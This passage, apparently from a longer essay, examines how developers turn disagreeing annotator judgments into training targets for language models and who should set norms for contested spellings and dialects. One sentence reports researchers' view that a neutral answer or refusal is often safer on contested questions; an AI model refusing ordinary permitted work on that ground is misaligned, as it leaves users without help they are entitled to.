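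A distribution shows that speakers differ but not which speakers. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published text classifiers with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator. Xu and Jurgens describe the training objective for models of this kind as the total error over every label that every annotator gave:

Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* loss(label of annotator *j* on text *i*, prediction for annotator *j* on text *i*)

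For the French speakers, a perfect model would have 60 outputs that favour *août* and 40 that favour *aout*.

Such a model can also preserve which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose 60% of speakers prefer the old spelling of one word and 60% prefer the old spelling of another. The share who prefer both old spellings could be anywhere from 20% to 60% if those two figures are all we know. A developer who wants to offer a consistently traditional setting would need to know how many people want one.

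The disadvantage is that each output needs enough labels from its own annotator. Muscato and colleagues tested a related design, which trains a separate classifier for each annotator and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each of the 18 annotators in their hate speech dataset had labelled only some of the posts. The combined classifiers were right on 91.5% of posts but scored only 47.8 on macro-F1, which gives the rare hateful posts as much weight as the harmless ones. A classifier that called every post harmless would get the same figures. A classifier trained on soft labels had almost the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of 72.3.

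*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues also published in 2022, predicts each annotator's vote from the text and the annotator's identity and demographic group. The developer then assembles a jury of predicted voters. A jury that mirrors the 100 French speakers would favour *août*, and one with more supporters of the 1990 changes would favour *aout*. The method does not determine who should sit on the jury, but it makes the composition explicit, unlike a majority vote among whoever happened to annotate.

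Later work has largely dealt with the shortage of labels. Xu and Jurgens describe models that represent each annotator by a learned list of numbers instead of a separate output. These models can handle thousands of annotators who each labelled a few texts. But if the developer combines the predictions by majority vote, the result is still *août* every time, even when the model predicts all 100 speakers perfectly.

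### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines predictions in a way that protects minorities. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe it as a method that fits a reward function to each cluster of annotators and then raises the lowest result. In symbols, the policy π maximises

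min over groups *g* of (average reward of π for group *g*)

Suppose the two French camps form the groups, and speakers receive 1 point for their own spelling and 0 for the other. If the policy writes *août* with probability *q*, the group that prefers *août* averages *q* and the other averages 1 − *q*. The lower average is highest when *q* is 0.5, so the policy writes each spelling half the time. It would do the same if one group had 95 people and the other had 5, because the objective does not depend on group size.

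The strength of each group's preference does matter. If speakers who prefer *août* hardly mind the alternative and receive 0.5 points for it, the best policy writes *août* only a third of the time. This seems reasonable, as long as a point means the same thing for both groups.

Pairwise votes cannot guarantee that, because they determine only the gaps between a group's scores. If every score of the first group rises by one point, its preferences stay the same, but the second group becomes the worst off unless the policy always writes *aout*, which leaves the groups level. The policy would therefore never write *août*. A developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale first, and the votes do not determine that scale.

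Halpern and colleagues object that the groups may not be stable. People who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups may supply too little data to train a reward function. Zhang and colleagues add that MaxMin-RLHF and distributional preference learning relied on simulated disagreements. The method may suit spelling norms better than most subjects, since people who have adopted a spelling reform probably form a more coherent group than people who share only an age or a gender, but this has yet to be tested.

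### Sets of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues instead train a small set of reward functions without using groups or annotators' identities. They call a set *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the French pair, three of five equally weighted functions would prefer *août* and two would prefer *aout*. The developer then trains a separate policy on each function. The training data are vote shares, and the aim is to minimise the average of

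(weighted share of functions that prefer A − share of annotators who prefer A)²

Matching the vote share on one pair of answers is easy, but matching thousands is hard because each function in the set must rank all answers consistently. Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable, even for a single prompt. An approximate set can be small, however. Copying the preferences of *k* randomly chosen annotators gives an average squared error of at most 1/(4*k*), so some set of 25 functions must have an error of 0.01 or less, meaning it is typically off by ten percentage points or less.

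In practice, the developer adds one function at a time. In the French case, the first function is trained on the vote shares and scores *août* higher. The set now predicts 100% support for *août*, but the true figure is 60%, so the error is −40 percentage points. The second function is trained on that error and scores *aout* higher. The program then recalculates the weights as 0.6 and 0.4, which removes the error. With real data, the developer keeps adding functions until the error on new prompts stops falling.

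The tests used four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from other reward models. In many cases, sets of two to four functions had lower error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at around six. The functions also ranked answers differently from one another.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because it reduces a single reward function's scores to a yes-or-no vote. On the French pair, such a vote would have a squared error of at least 0.16. But if the scores are read as probabilities, an ordinary reward model with a gap of 0.405 predicts 60% support and has no error. The set is more useful at the next stage, when policies are trained. With β at 0.1, a single policy trained on that gap writes *août* in 98% of its answers. Five policies trained on a calibrated set, with one chosen at random for each request, would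 write it in about 60%, provided that β is low enough for each policy to follow its own reward function closely.

Without annotators' identities, the method cannot recover actual camps of speakers. Many different populations would produce the same vote shares, as with the two words whose old spellings each have 60% support. One of the five policies might combine old and new spellings in a way that few French speakers do. Matching votes on pairs also doesn't guarantee that the set of policies reproduces people's favourites among three or more spellings.

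Halpern and colleagues worry that a set might include functions that encode extreme views, and show how a developer can remove them at limited cost to calibration. A function counts as an outlier if it disagrees with the population much more often than the best possible function does. In a community with two camps that disagree only about spelling, this rule could remove the minority's function. If calibration is perfect and the threshold is twice the lowest possible disagreement, a function that represents any camp smaller than a third is an outlier. The function for the 40 French speakers would stay in the set, but a community in which one person in ten writes Taraškievica might lose that norm. The step is optional, and developers should probably skip it for language norms.

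Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model without reward functions, directly on the shares of people who gave each answer to a survey question. On new questions, the model's answers came much closer to the human shares. But a model trained the same way on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. A developer who taught a model the correct proportions of two spellings would therefore need to check that it kept its other abilities.

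### Five ways of merging toxicity ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping disagreement improves a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 answers concerned gender and came from a model without safety filters. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

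The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. Two experts evaluated 50 answers to check these scores and a similar measure of emotional awareness, and they agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the same models before DPO.

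| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest scale point | −0.229 |
| Keep the most common rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging, which also leaves one label per answer, performed about as well as keeping every rating, so it is unclear why majority voting did badly. The five-point scale may be the reason. Three people can easily choose three different points, and the majority label is then a random pick. This would explain why majority voting did little better than keeping one person's rating.

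The amount of data may also matter. Keeping every rating gives a model more examples than keeping one per answer, and requiring full agreement leaves very few. Ali and colleagues do not report making the five sets equal in size. Size cannot explain all the results, since averaging did well with one label per answer, but it may explain much of the poor result for full agreement.

Another of their experiments supports recording how strongly raters agree or disagree. Training on all the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, but the reduction was only 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to plain agreement or disagreement and dropped the neutral ones.

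None of this tests language norms. Participants disagreed about how toxic an answer was, but the researchers could still count lower toxicity as an improvement. Spelling has no corresponding measure, because writing *août* less often is an improvement only for people who prefer *aout*. A comparable experiment on usage would have to ask people on each side separately how well the trained model served them.

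### How many votes a share needs

Soft labels and pairwise calibration rely on the recorded share, which a few votes measure poorly. If a true share *p* of speakers prefers *août* and *n* of them vote, the recorded share has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.6, the standard error is about 0.24 for four annotators and 0.05 for a hundred. Four people cannot produce a 60% share, because the only possible results are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If 5% of a community uses a norm, four randomly chosen annotators will include none of these people 81% of the time.

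Halpern and colleagues allow for this in their analysis. Even a perfectly calibrated set of functions will miss the recorded shares by an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 0.06 for the French pair with four annotators. This amount is the same for every set of functions, so on average it favours none of them, and training on many pairs can still find a good set.

Disagreement over spelling is easier to measure because the same two forms recur. If *août* and *aout* appear in 1,000 pairs and four new people judge each pair, the developer has 4,000 votes and can estimate the share of people who prefer each spelling with a standard error below 0.01. But annotation projects reuse their workers. If the same 50 people cast all 4,000 votes and always choose their own spelling, the developer has only 50 independent answers, and the standard error is about 0.07. For a disputed norm, recruiting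 more people therefore improves the estimate more than collecting more votes from each person.

### What to write once the split is known

Even if the developer has recruited enough people and knows that exactly 60% prefer *août*, the output depends on how the developer uses that figure. The first row of the table assumes a starting model that writes both spellings equally often, and the third assumes that both camps care equally.

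| Use of the 60/40 split | Share of answers with *août* |
|---|---|
| One score from soft labels, with β at 0.1 | 98% |
| Majority vote of individual predictions | 100% |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | 50% |
| Calibrated set, one policy drawn at random by weight | 60% |
| Calibrated set, one policy matched to each user | Depends on who is asking |

Halpern and colleagues present random selection and matching as options for different purposes. They also suggest combining the policies' answers into one, or showing the user several. For highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but a model has to choose a spelling for every word it writes. The vote shares do not determine which row of the table the developer should choose.

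## Whose judgments should set the target

If 60% of all French speakers prefer *août*, the share is probably lower among pupils in Nova Scotia, who learn the new spellings at school. A developer could measure both shares accurately and would still have to decide which one matters. A model's *reference population* is the group whose judgments define success for it.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate this choice from the question of what a model should do with disagreement. They reviewed 70 works on *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to preserve differences between people's preferences when training models. A model can cover the range of views people hold (Overton pluralism), follow a specified perspective (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people would (distributional pluralism). For the French word, it could explain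 that both spellings are correct, copy the user's spelling, or write *août* 60% of the time. Whichever behaviour developers choose, they can measure success against a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Only 29 of the 70 works specified both the behaviour and a real group clearly enough for Wu and Bodhwani to classify them.

If every person belongs to exactly one group, the groups' answers add up to the population's answers as follows:

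P(*y* | *x*) = Σ*_g* *w_g* P(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *x* is a question, *y* an answer, *g* a group and *w_g* that group's share of the population. The formula gives a total from the groups' answers, but those answers can't be recovered from the total, because many different sets of group answers give the same total.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model reverses the two, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. The model appears to match the population perfectly, because both choose A half the time overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points within each group. If A is a dialect spelling, the model writes it mostly to people who prefer another spelling. If each user gets a form at random, in the proportions the model uses for their group, only 32% get the form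 they prefer. A model that matched each group would raise that to 68%. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a developer should check results for each group separately.

### Scots Wikipedia and the people who write the text

If a developer doesn't choose a reference population, it defaults to the people who wrote the training text. For small languages, they can be an unusual group. *Lost in Translation* (2023) notes that clean text in these languages often comes from a few sources, such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings.

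In Scotland's 2011 census, about a million and a half people reported using and understanding Scots to some degree, according to Education Scotland. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak the language had written a large part of Scots Wikipedia. Verdict reported that the teenager had translated individual words, sometimes incorrectly, and kept English grammar and sentence structure.

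*The Big Wiki Rewrite* (Scots Language Centre, 2020) puts the number of articles the teenager started at about 20,000, and other counts are closer to 23,000. Scots Wikipedia had about 55,000 articles in 2018, so this was roughly 40% of them. Rivero (2020) wrote in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* that the teenager was responsible for most of the site. That seems too high for new articles, although the teenager also expanded many existing ones. The dates are also uncertain. According to the Scots Language Centre, the teenager started around 2008 at age 12 and was 19 in 2020, which is impossible. Verdict dates the edits from 2013 to 2020, which fits the ages.

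*ParaNames* (2022) notes that the text was part of the training data for Multilingual BERT, the mBERT used in the Luxembourgish experiments. Counting word forms would not have exposed the problem, since one prolific writer's consistent habits can look like a well-established norm. Even a large Wikipedia can come mostly from one source. Rivero reports that a single bot wrote almost all of the Cebuano Wikipedia, then second in size only to the English one, for a language with 16 million speakers.

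Scots speakers do not agree on a standard. "Everyone's got their own standard," the Scots activist Len Pennie says in National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?*. But speakers from different regions could agree that the teenager's articles were not Scots, because rejecting a text takes much less agreement than choosing a norm. More than 100 people offered to help rewrite the articles. *Scots Wiki* (Thomas, 2020) describes how volunteers appointed new Scots-speaking administrators and discussed spelling and dialect, and how organisers found tasks for helpers who knew little Scots. Once people began writing replacements, they could no longer avoid disputes about form.

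### Five candidate populations

Counting all speakers equally is the easiest rule to defend, because it doesn't require explaining why one person's judgment should count more than another's. It works badly when most of the people counted have little stake in the result. The Scottish census figure includes both people who write poetry in Scots and people who can only follow a conversation in it. It would be odd to give both groups equal say over whether a verb form is right.

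A system's current users have to read what it writes, and the developer already has a way to ask them. But asking only them leaves out people who have stopped using the system. If an assistant answers only in the standard variety and dialect speakers stop using it, the remaining users will report that they are happy with the standard. The developer would then have evidence for the policy, but only from the users who stayed under it.

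Fluent or first-language speakers can catch mistakes that others miss, as the Scots case shows, but it is hard to decide who qualifies. A rule that admits only first-language speakers would exclude Nigerians who learned English at school from judging Nigerian English. In an endangered language, the remaining first-language speakers may be few and old, and their usage may lack words for much of what younger people want to discuss.

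A language academy or an elected body can publish its decisions and take responsibility for them, and voters can replace the members of an elected body. But most of those voters may belong to another speech community. A parliament elected mainly by Turkish speakers, for example, would have a poor claim to decide how Kurdish should be written. A national body also has no authority over speakers abroad.

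The last candidate is the group that bears the stigma or risks losing its language. Its members have more at stake, and votes do not measure that, as the earlier example of readers who could not read Latin letters showed. But escaping stigma and preventing language loss can require opposite policies. A parent who has lost jobs because of their dialect may want an assistant to answer their children only in the standard, while a neighbour who fears that the dialect will disappear wants the assistant to use it. Both have suffered from the same prejudice, so we cannot choose between them by giving priority to those who suffer.

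No single population suits every decision. Fluent speakers are the right people to judge whether a text is Scots at all. Dialect speakers have the best claim to judge how an assistant should answer them, and everyone who has to read a public notice has a claim to judge how it should be written.

### Who belongs to the community

Even after choosing "speakers" as the reference population, a developer has to decide whether to count people whose membership others dispute.

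Learners are one such group. The person who wrote the Scots articles wanted to promote the language, and excluding beginners would have prevented a lot of damage. But a language that few children acquire at home needs learners to survive. About 4.3% of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently, while about 30% can say more than a few words or phrases. Fluent speakers would have about one vote in seven if everyone in the larger group voted equally, but limiting the vote to them would exclude most of the people who are trying to use the language.

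Diaspora speakers often have a claim through family history rather than daily use. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, an account by the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, reports that 84% of the members of the tribes the broadcaster serves live outside their home region, the Far North of New Zealand. Some may want a model to preserve their grandparents' speech, while people who stayed may have changed how they speak.

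Activists usually know the history of a norm and care about it more than other speakers, but they may write in a way that few others do. A Belarusian who adopts Taraškievica as an adult can look like an outsider when judged by how most Belarusians write. That person may reply that most Belarusians use the official norm because schools gave them no choice, so counting current users would reproduce the effect of the state's decision.

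Asking the community to settle these disputes leads to a regress. Before speakers can vote on whether learners belong, somebody has to decide whether learners may vote on that question. A committee could decide, but then somebody has to choose the committee. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. No voting rule solves it, because each one needs a list of voters to start with.

In practice, developers can stop the regress in several ways, none of them neutral. They can let people identify themselves as speakers, which would have counted the person who wrote the Scots articles as a speaker. They can start with a few undisputed members and add whomever those members recognise, but Taraškievica writers and official-norm writers might recognise different people. Or they can rely on an institution that predates the model, such as a tribe with its own genealogies, and accept its existing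 exclusions.

The dispute over whose judgments count does not always affect the result. Suppose 60 of 100 speakers whose membership in the community is undisputed prefer form A, as do 12 of 40 learners and 6 of 30 diaspora speakers. Form A keeps its majority if either learners or diaspora speakers are added to the first group (72 of 140 or 66 of 130), but loses it if both are added (78 of 170).

| People counted | Share who prefer A |
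|---|---|
| Undisputed speakers | 60.0% |
| With learners | 51.4% |
| With diaspora speakers | 50.8% |
| With both | 45.9% |

A keeps its majority if the developer adds either group alone but loses it if the developer adds both. Calculating all four results shows whether the membership dispute matters for this form. If it does, the developer can report that the answer depends on who counts as a member. If A had won in every row, the developer could have used A without deciding who belongs.

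### Three ways to weight a small dialect group

How much weight each group's judgments receive matters as much as which groups are included. Suppose a country has 950 speakers of the standard variety for every 50 speakers of a dialect, and a developer must make two decisions about a public-service assistant. The first is whether it should reply in the dialect to messages written in the dialect, which 90% of dialect speakers and 20% of standard speakers want. The second is whether it should write notices to the whole population in the dialect, which all dialect speakers and 5% of standard speakers favour.

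With equal weight per person, support for dialect replies is

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%

With equal weight per group, it is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%

A third rule counts everyone's judgments equally but gives the dialect group a veto over how the assistant treats the group's dialect. The group could, for example, stop the assistant from answering dialect messages in the standard variety.

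| Rule | Replies to dialect messages | Notices to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | Standard (23.5% want dialect) | Standard (9.75% want dialect) |
| Equal weight per group | Dialect (55% want it) | Dialect (52.5% want it) |
| Veto on the group's own variety | Dialect, because the group blocks the standard | Standard |

If each person's judgment has equal weight, standard speakers decide the form of replies that they will hardly ever see. Giving each group equal weight corrects this, but each dialect speaker then counts as much as 19 standard speakers, so a form that fewer than one person in ten wants ends up in notices to everyone. Training can enlarge the effect of the weighting. If a reward model learned the weighted shares exactly, and the policy started with equal odds of dialect and standard replies and trained with β at 0.1, almost no replies would be in dialect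 under per-person weights, compared with about 88% under per-group weights.

Giving each group equal weight also rewards groups for splitting. If the dialect speakers persuade the developer that northern and southern speakers are separate groups with the same opinions, their combined weight rises from a half to two thirds. Whoever draws up the list of groups can therefore change the outcome even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

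The veto gives the most reasonable result in both columns, but it cannot choose among the options that remain, so it will not settle a dispute between two dialect spellings. Someone also has to hold the veto. If a majority of the dialect group exercises it, the 10% of dialect speakers who want replies in the standard will not get them unless the assistant lets individual users change the setting.

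Developers can check any of these rules by calculating what Xu and colleagues call *minority regret*, which is how much worse a minority fares than it would under the model that suits it best. If people get one point for a reply in the form they want and zero otherwise, standard replies give the dialect group an average of 0.1 and dialect replies would give it 0.9. The regret is 0.8, which the 23.5% support figure does not show.

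### Te Hiku Media and control over data

Te Hiku Media has used something close to this veto. This radio station and technology organisation in Kaitaia belongs collectively to five Far North tribes, or *iwi*. At a meeting in May 2013, elders and other native speakers approved its move into digital work and confirmed its purpose of nurturing the Māori language "unique to the homelands" of the region. So the reference population for its tools was fairly clear before it trained any model.

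The organisation develops a model that turns Māori speech into text. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that made fewer errors overall but had trouble with Far North speech. Native speakers there commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, but they still spell it with *wh*. Earlier versions had handled this correctly. The new one sometimes spelled a word as it was pronounced and split it in two, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

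Two or three language and data specialists review each version alongside three or four engineers and data scientists. They held the model back because of this failure, even though its overall error rate had fallen. They would have released it despite a new tendency to confuse the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word was grammatical in those sentences. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had led the model to write every *h* sound as *h*. It added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. The problem went away, and the overall error rate fell further.

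The veto took some time but did not reduce accuracy in this case. The case was also easy, since nobody defended *haka mua*. A dispute over which of two regional forms a model should write would have strained the specialists' authority more.

Te Hiku could insist on its standard because it controlled the recordings. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, and how the community then had to act to keep companies from obtaining the data. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of such data, not its owner. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence places the data and the tools built from them under Māori custom and directs any benefits to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not release the data openly but considers requests for access.

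Advocates disagree about how far such control should go. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) calls for regions whose languages have been pushed aside online to have "absolute authority" over language data. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that the Māori technologist Amber Craig likewise wants data to remain in Māori hands. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) looks for common themes in three sets of Indigenous data principles and arrives at shared control. It also describes a tension between keeping sovereignty over data and using technology that could help revive a language.

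Commercial assistants already write fluent Māori in the standardised form that schools teach, which they learned from text whose authors never agreed to this use. A community can't stop them by holding back its own model. If it also withholds its dialect recordings, commercial systems will probably keep getting the dialect wrong, and its own members may use them anyway. Te Hiku could fairly answer that companies that took data without asking are unlikely to treat a dialect with care. Conditional access is a possible compromise. A media release published by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, sets conditions on reusing recordings, including a review of whether the tools handle dialect better.

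Even when a community controls its data, how broadly to define that community remains an open question. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato, who helped build a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, hopes individual tribes will have their own language models instead of one for all Māori. This would protect regional usage, but each model would have far less text to learn from.

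### Surveys, panels and community review

Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They recommend that developers define the target population, recruit annotators by quota and correct any remaining imbalance with weights. If dialect speakers make up 5% of the population but only two of 100 annotators, each of the two gets a weight of 2.5. This restores the right proportion, but two people's habits then represent a whole dialect, and weighting can't help if the pool contains no dialect speakers. Surveys work best for questions people already have a view on, such as which spelling they prefer.

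A citizens' panel suits questions that people need time to think about. The developer draws members by lot, and they hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. A panel might learn, for instance, that some older readers cannot read the script most members favour. But if 5% of the population speaks a dialect, a random panel of 50 will include only two or three dialect speakers on average, and none about 8% of the time. Reserved seats would solve this, though choosing how many to reserve is another decision about weights. The panel will probably also hold its discussions in the standard variety, which gives an advantage to people at ease in it.

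Community review relies on a few people with detailed knowledge. It can catch failures that don't show up in overall scores, as it did at Te Hiku. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes another example, a platform run by speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Volunteers translate sentences from English, and elders lead the review. *Vavanagi* also proposes a scale of five levels of involvement, from consulting a community to letting it govern the project. The scale is useful because developers may describe a brief consultation as community involvement, even if the community had no power to stop anything.

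Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, can improve the last step of any of these procedures. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use it when people's feedback conflicts, and that one question to settle is who gives the feedback. Developers can use the theory to check whether a rule favours compromise spellings or rewards insincere votes. It helps less with deciding who should vote, since its standard results assume that the set of voters has already been chosen.

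The most serious objection to community procedures is that they can entrench local elites. They may repeat the pattern Haugen described, in which an elite's variety becomes the norm, because people with education, standing and free time are more likely to attend meetings and be seen as experts. In Papua New Guinea, where Tok Pisin is spreading, younger Hula speakers may mix it into their speech. Elders could remove the Tok Pisin words in good faith, and the model would then learn a Hula that younger speakers do not use. An outside developer who accepted the result as "the community's choice" would be siding with the elders.

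The objection is a reason to limit what reviewers can do, but not to leave the decision to the developer, who is also an elite and a more distant one. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. Reviewers could likewise record objections so that a later team can reopen the question. Restricting reviewers to a veto also helps, unless they veto every sentence that contains a Tok Pisin word. A developer can test for this by showing rejected sentences to a random sample of speakers. If most speakers find the sentences acceptable, the reviewers are probably enforcing a norm of their own.

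## Which form the model should write

Even after a developer has decided whose judgments count and measured them accurately, the assistant still writes to one person at a time. It cannot infer that person's preference from the fact that 60% of French speakers prefer *août*. The developer therefore needs an *output rule*, which picks a form for each answer based on what the assistant knows about the user and the task.

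### Five output rules

A developer can set one default for everyone, make the assistant copy the user's variety, offer a setting, have the assistant ask the user, or vary the output in proportion to usage. The choice matters most when the user has given no sign of a preference, as in the request for the names of the summer months. It hardly matters when a user writes "please use the new spelling", since most developers would let an explicit request override any of these rules.

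| Output rule | The user has written *aout* | The user has given no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | *août* | *août* |
| Copy the user | *aout* | Needs a default |
| User setting | Whatever the setting says | The developer's default, unless the user has changed it |
| Ask | *aout*, perhaps after checking | A question, then a default if the user ignores it |
| Vary with usage | *août* in 60% of answers | *août* in 60% of answers |

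A fixed default is predictable and easy to check, which suits a railway's public notices. It works even when the user's variety of the language is unclear, because it ignores that variety. But it always disadvantages people who write another way.

Copying the user's spelling lets the model adapt to each user, but short messages provide little evidence. The 1990 French spelling changes affect so few words that most questions in French don't show which spelling the user prefers. The evidence can also be misleading, because the user may have pasted in a colleague's text or a phone's autocorrect may have chosen the spelling. Nor does the spelling of one word reliably predict the spelling of another. Canadians usually write *colour*, like the British, but *organize*, like Americans, so an assistant that sees *colour* and answers with *organise* would usually get a Canadian user's spelling wrong.

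A setting spares the assistant from guessing, but it offers only the varieties that someone chose to include, and it doesn't help users who never find it. Asking users produces better evidence but interrupts them. One question about script before a long piece of work is reasonable, but a question about every word with two spellings would drive people away. The assistant can ask "Is this way of writing all right for you?" rather than "Do you speak African American English?", which comes close to asking about the user's race.

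A developer whose model copies the user's form, offers a setting or asks the user which form to use still has to choose a default for when the user doesn't indicate a preference.

Varying the output with usage needs no separate default, but it serves individual users badly. If 60% of users prefer *août* and the model writes it in a random 60% of answers, the chance that a user gets the preferred spelling is

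0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Always writing *août* would satisfy 60% of readers. If the model instead samples a spelling each time the word for August appears, fewer than one in a hundred documents that use the word ten times will keep the same spelling throughout. Sampling once per document makes the spelling consistent, but it suits only 52% of readers.

The same rule works well for a survey. A researcher who asks a model to predict how a hundred French speakers would write a sentence wants about sixty versions with *août*, because the researcher is trying to learn how usage splits. But the reader of a single document gains nothing from someone else having received the other spelling.

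Proportions can also make sense across everything an institution publishes, since each text can stay in one norm. Norway's Nynorsk quota for public service information works this way. A public body could set a similar quota for the notices its assistant writes, because the assistant has no single user whose norm it could follow there.

Assistants also write texts that users send to other people, and for these the user's own variety is weaker evidence of which form to write. Someone who chats with an assistant in AAE and then asks it for a job application letter may want to address the employer differently. The assistant should consider who will read the letter, and ask the user if that is unclear.

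### What OpenAI's published policy covers

OpenAI's policy resembles a default that the user can override. The company's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model should set them aside when the user asks or when contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history weigh against them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

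Neither the overview nor the ranking of instructions mentions dialect or script. If spelling counts as a guideline, a user who writes *aout* has given the model a reason to switch to that spelling. A company that builds a product on the model could still require *août*, and its instruction would outrank the user's.

In the October 2026 revision, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes several new pages on context. The model should use what it knows about a user, but should not overgeneralise from it or reveal private information. On that advice, one Taraškievica word in an old conversation would not justify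 always writing to a Belarusian in that norm.

The changes to OpenAI's Model Spec are general and don't set rules for particular dialects or scripts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions one of them, a default of following relevant social norms. This default gives little help with a contested spelling, because people disagree about which norm is relevant. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, and the company says the models people use do not yet fully match it, so only tests can show what they write.

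### How models have handled varieties of English

In 2024, ChatGPT wrote mostly American English by default. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. Two reviewers then looked for ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The table shows the number of features in the replies as a percentage of the number in the messages.

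| Variety of the message | Features retained |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure overstates how well the model retained British English, because nearly all the British features it kept are also normal in American English. Spelling is a clearer measure. About 45% of the British messages contained distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies to them did.

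A Jamaican letter writer may want a reply in standard English, so low retention alone does not show that anything went wrong. Fleisig and colleagues therefore had native speakers of each variety rate replies on five-point scales. When GPT-3.5 was given no instruction about style, raters found its replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. AAE speakers, however, did not rate the replies to AAE as more stereotyping.

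These gaps are hard to interpret because each variety had its own raters and the messages came from different sources, including letters, text messages and Reddit posts. Some of the difference may come from the topics or from how strictly each group used the scales.

The comparison between instructions is sounder because the same varieties appear on both sides. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, its ratings rose by 9% for stereotyping and fell by 6% for comprehension. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but seemed 18% more stereotyping. The increase was 39% for the two standard varieties and 14% for the rest, so GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated every style it copied. One Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was responding "like people like me", while a Singaporean found the overdone local English in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

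Those models are long out of date. *DialectLLM* asked 17 newer ones to identify which of nine national varieties of English was used in artificial conversations. The best model was right only about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English 33% of the time and called it American almost as often. Qwen3-235B called it American in 69% of cases. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may do better.

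Misidentifying where a user is from can affect meaning as well as style. A British user who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear, but an assistant that takes the user for an American will order trousers. Extra training helps, though less on real texts than on conversations similar to the training data. A small Qwen model improved from about 30% to about 90% on the shortest such conversations, but only from 38.9% to 58.3% on real texts from six countries.

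Recognising a variety doesn't settle how much of it an assistant should use. For *DialectLLM*, linguists went through a standard list of grammatical features for their own varieties and marked which ones an assistant should produce. For some varieties, they rejected up to 90% of the list. Speakers of six varieties then compared replies restricted to the approved features with replies that used the full range of features common among speakers. They preferred the restricted reply in 81% of pairs and the fuller one in 4%, with no clear preference in the rest. The preference for restricted replies ranged from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English.

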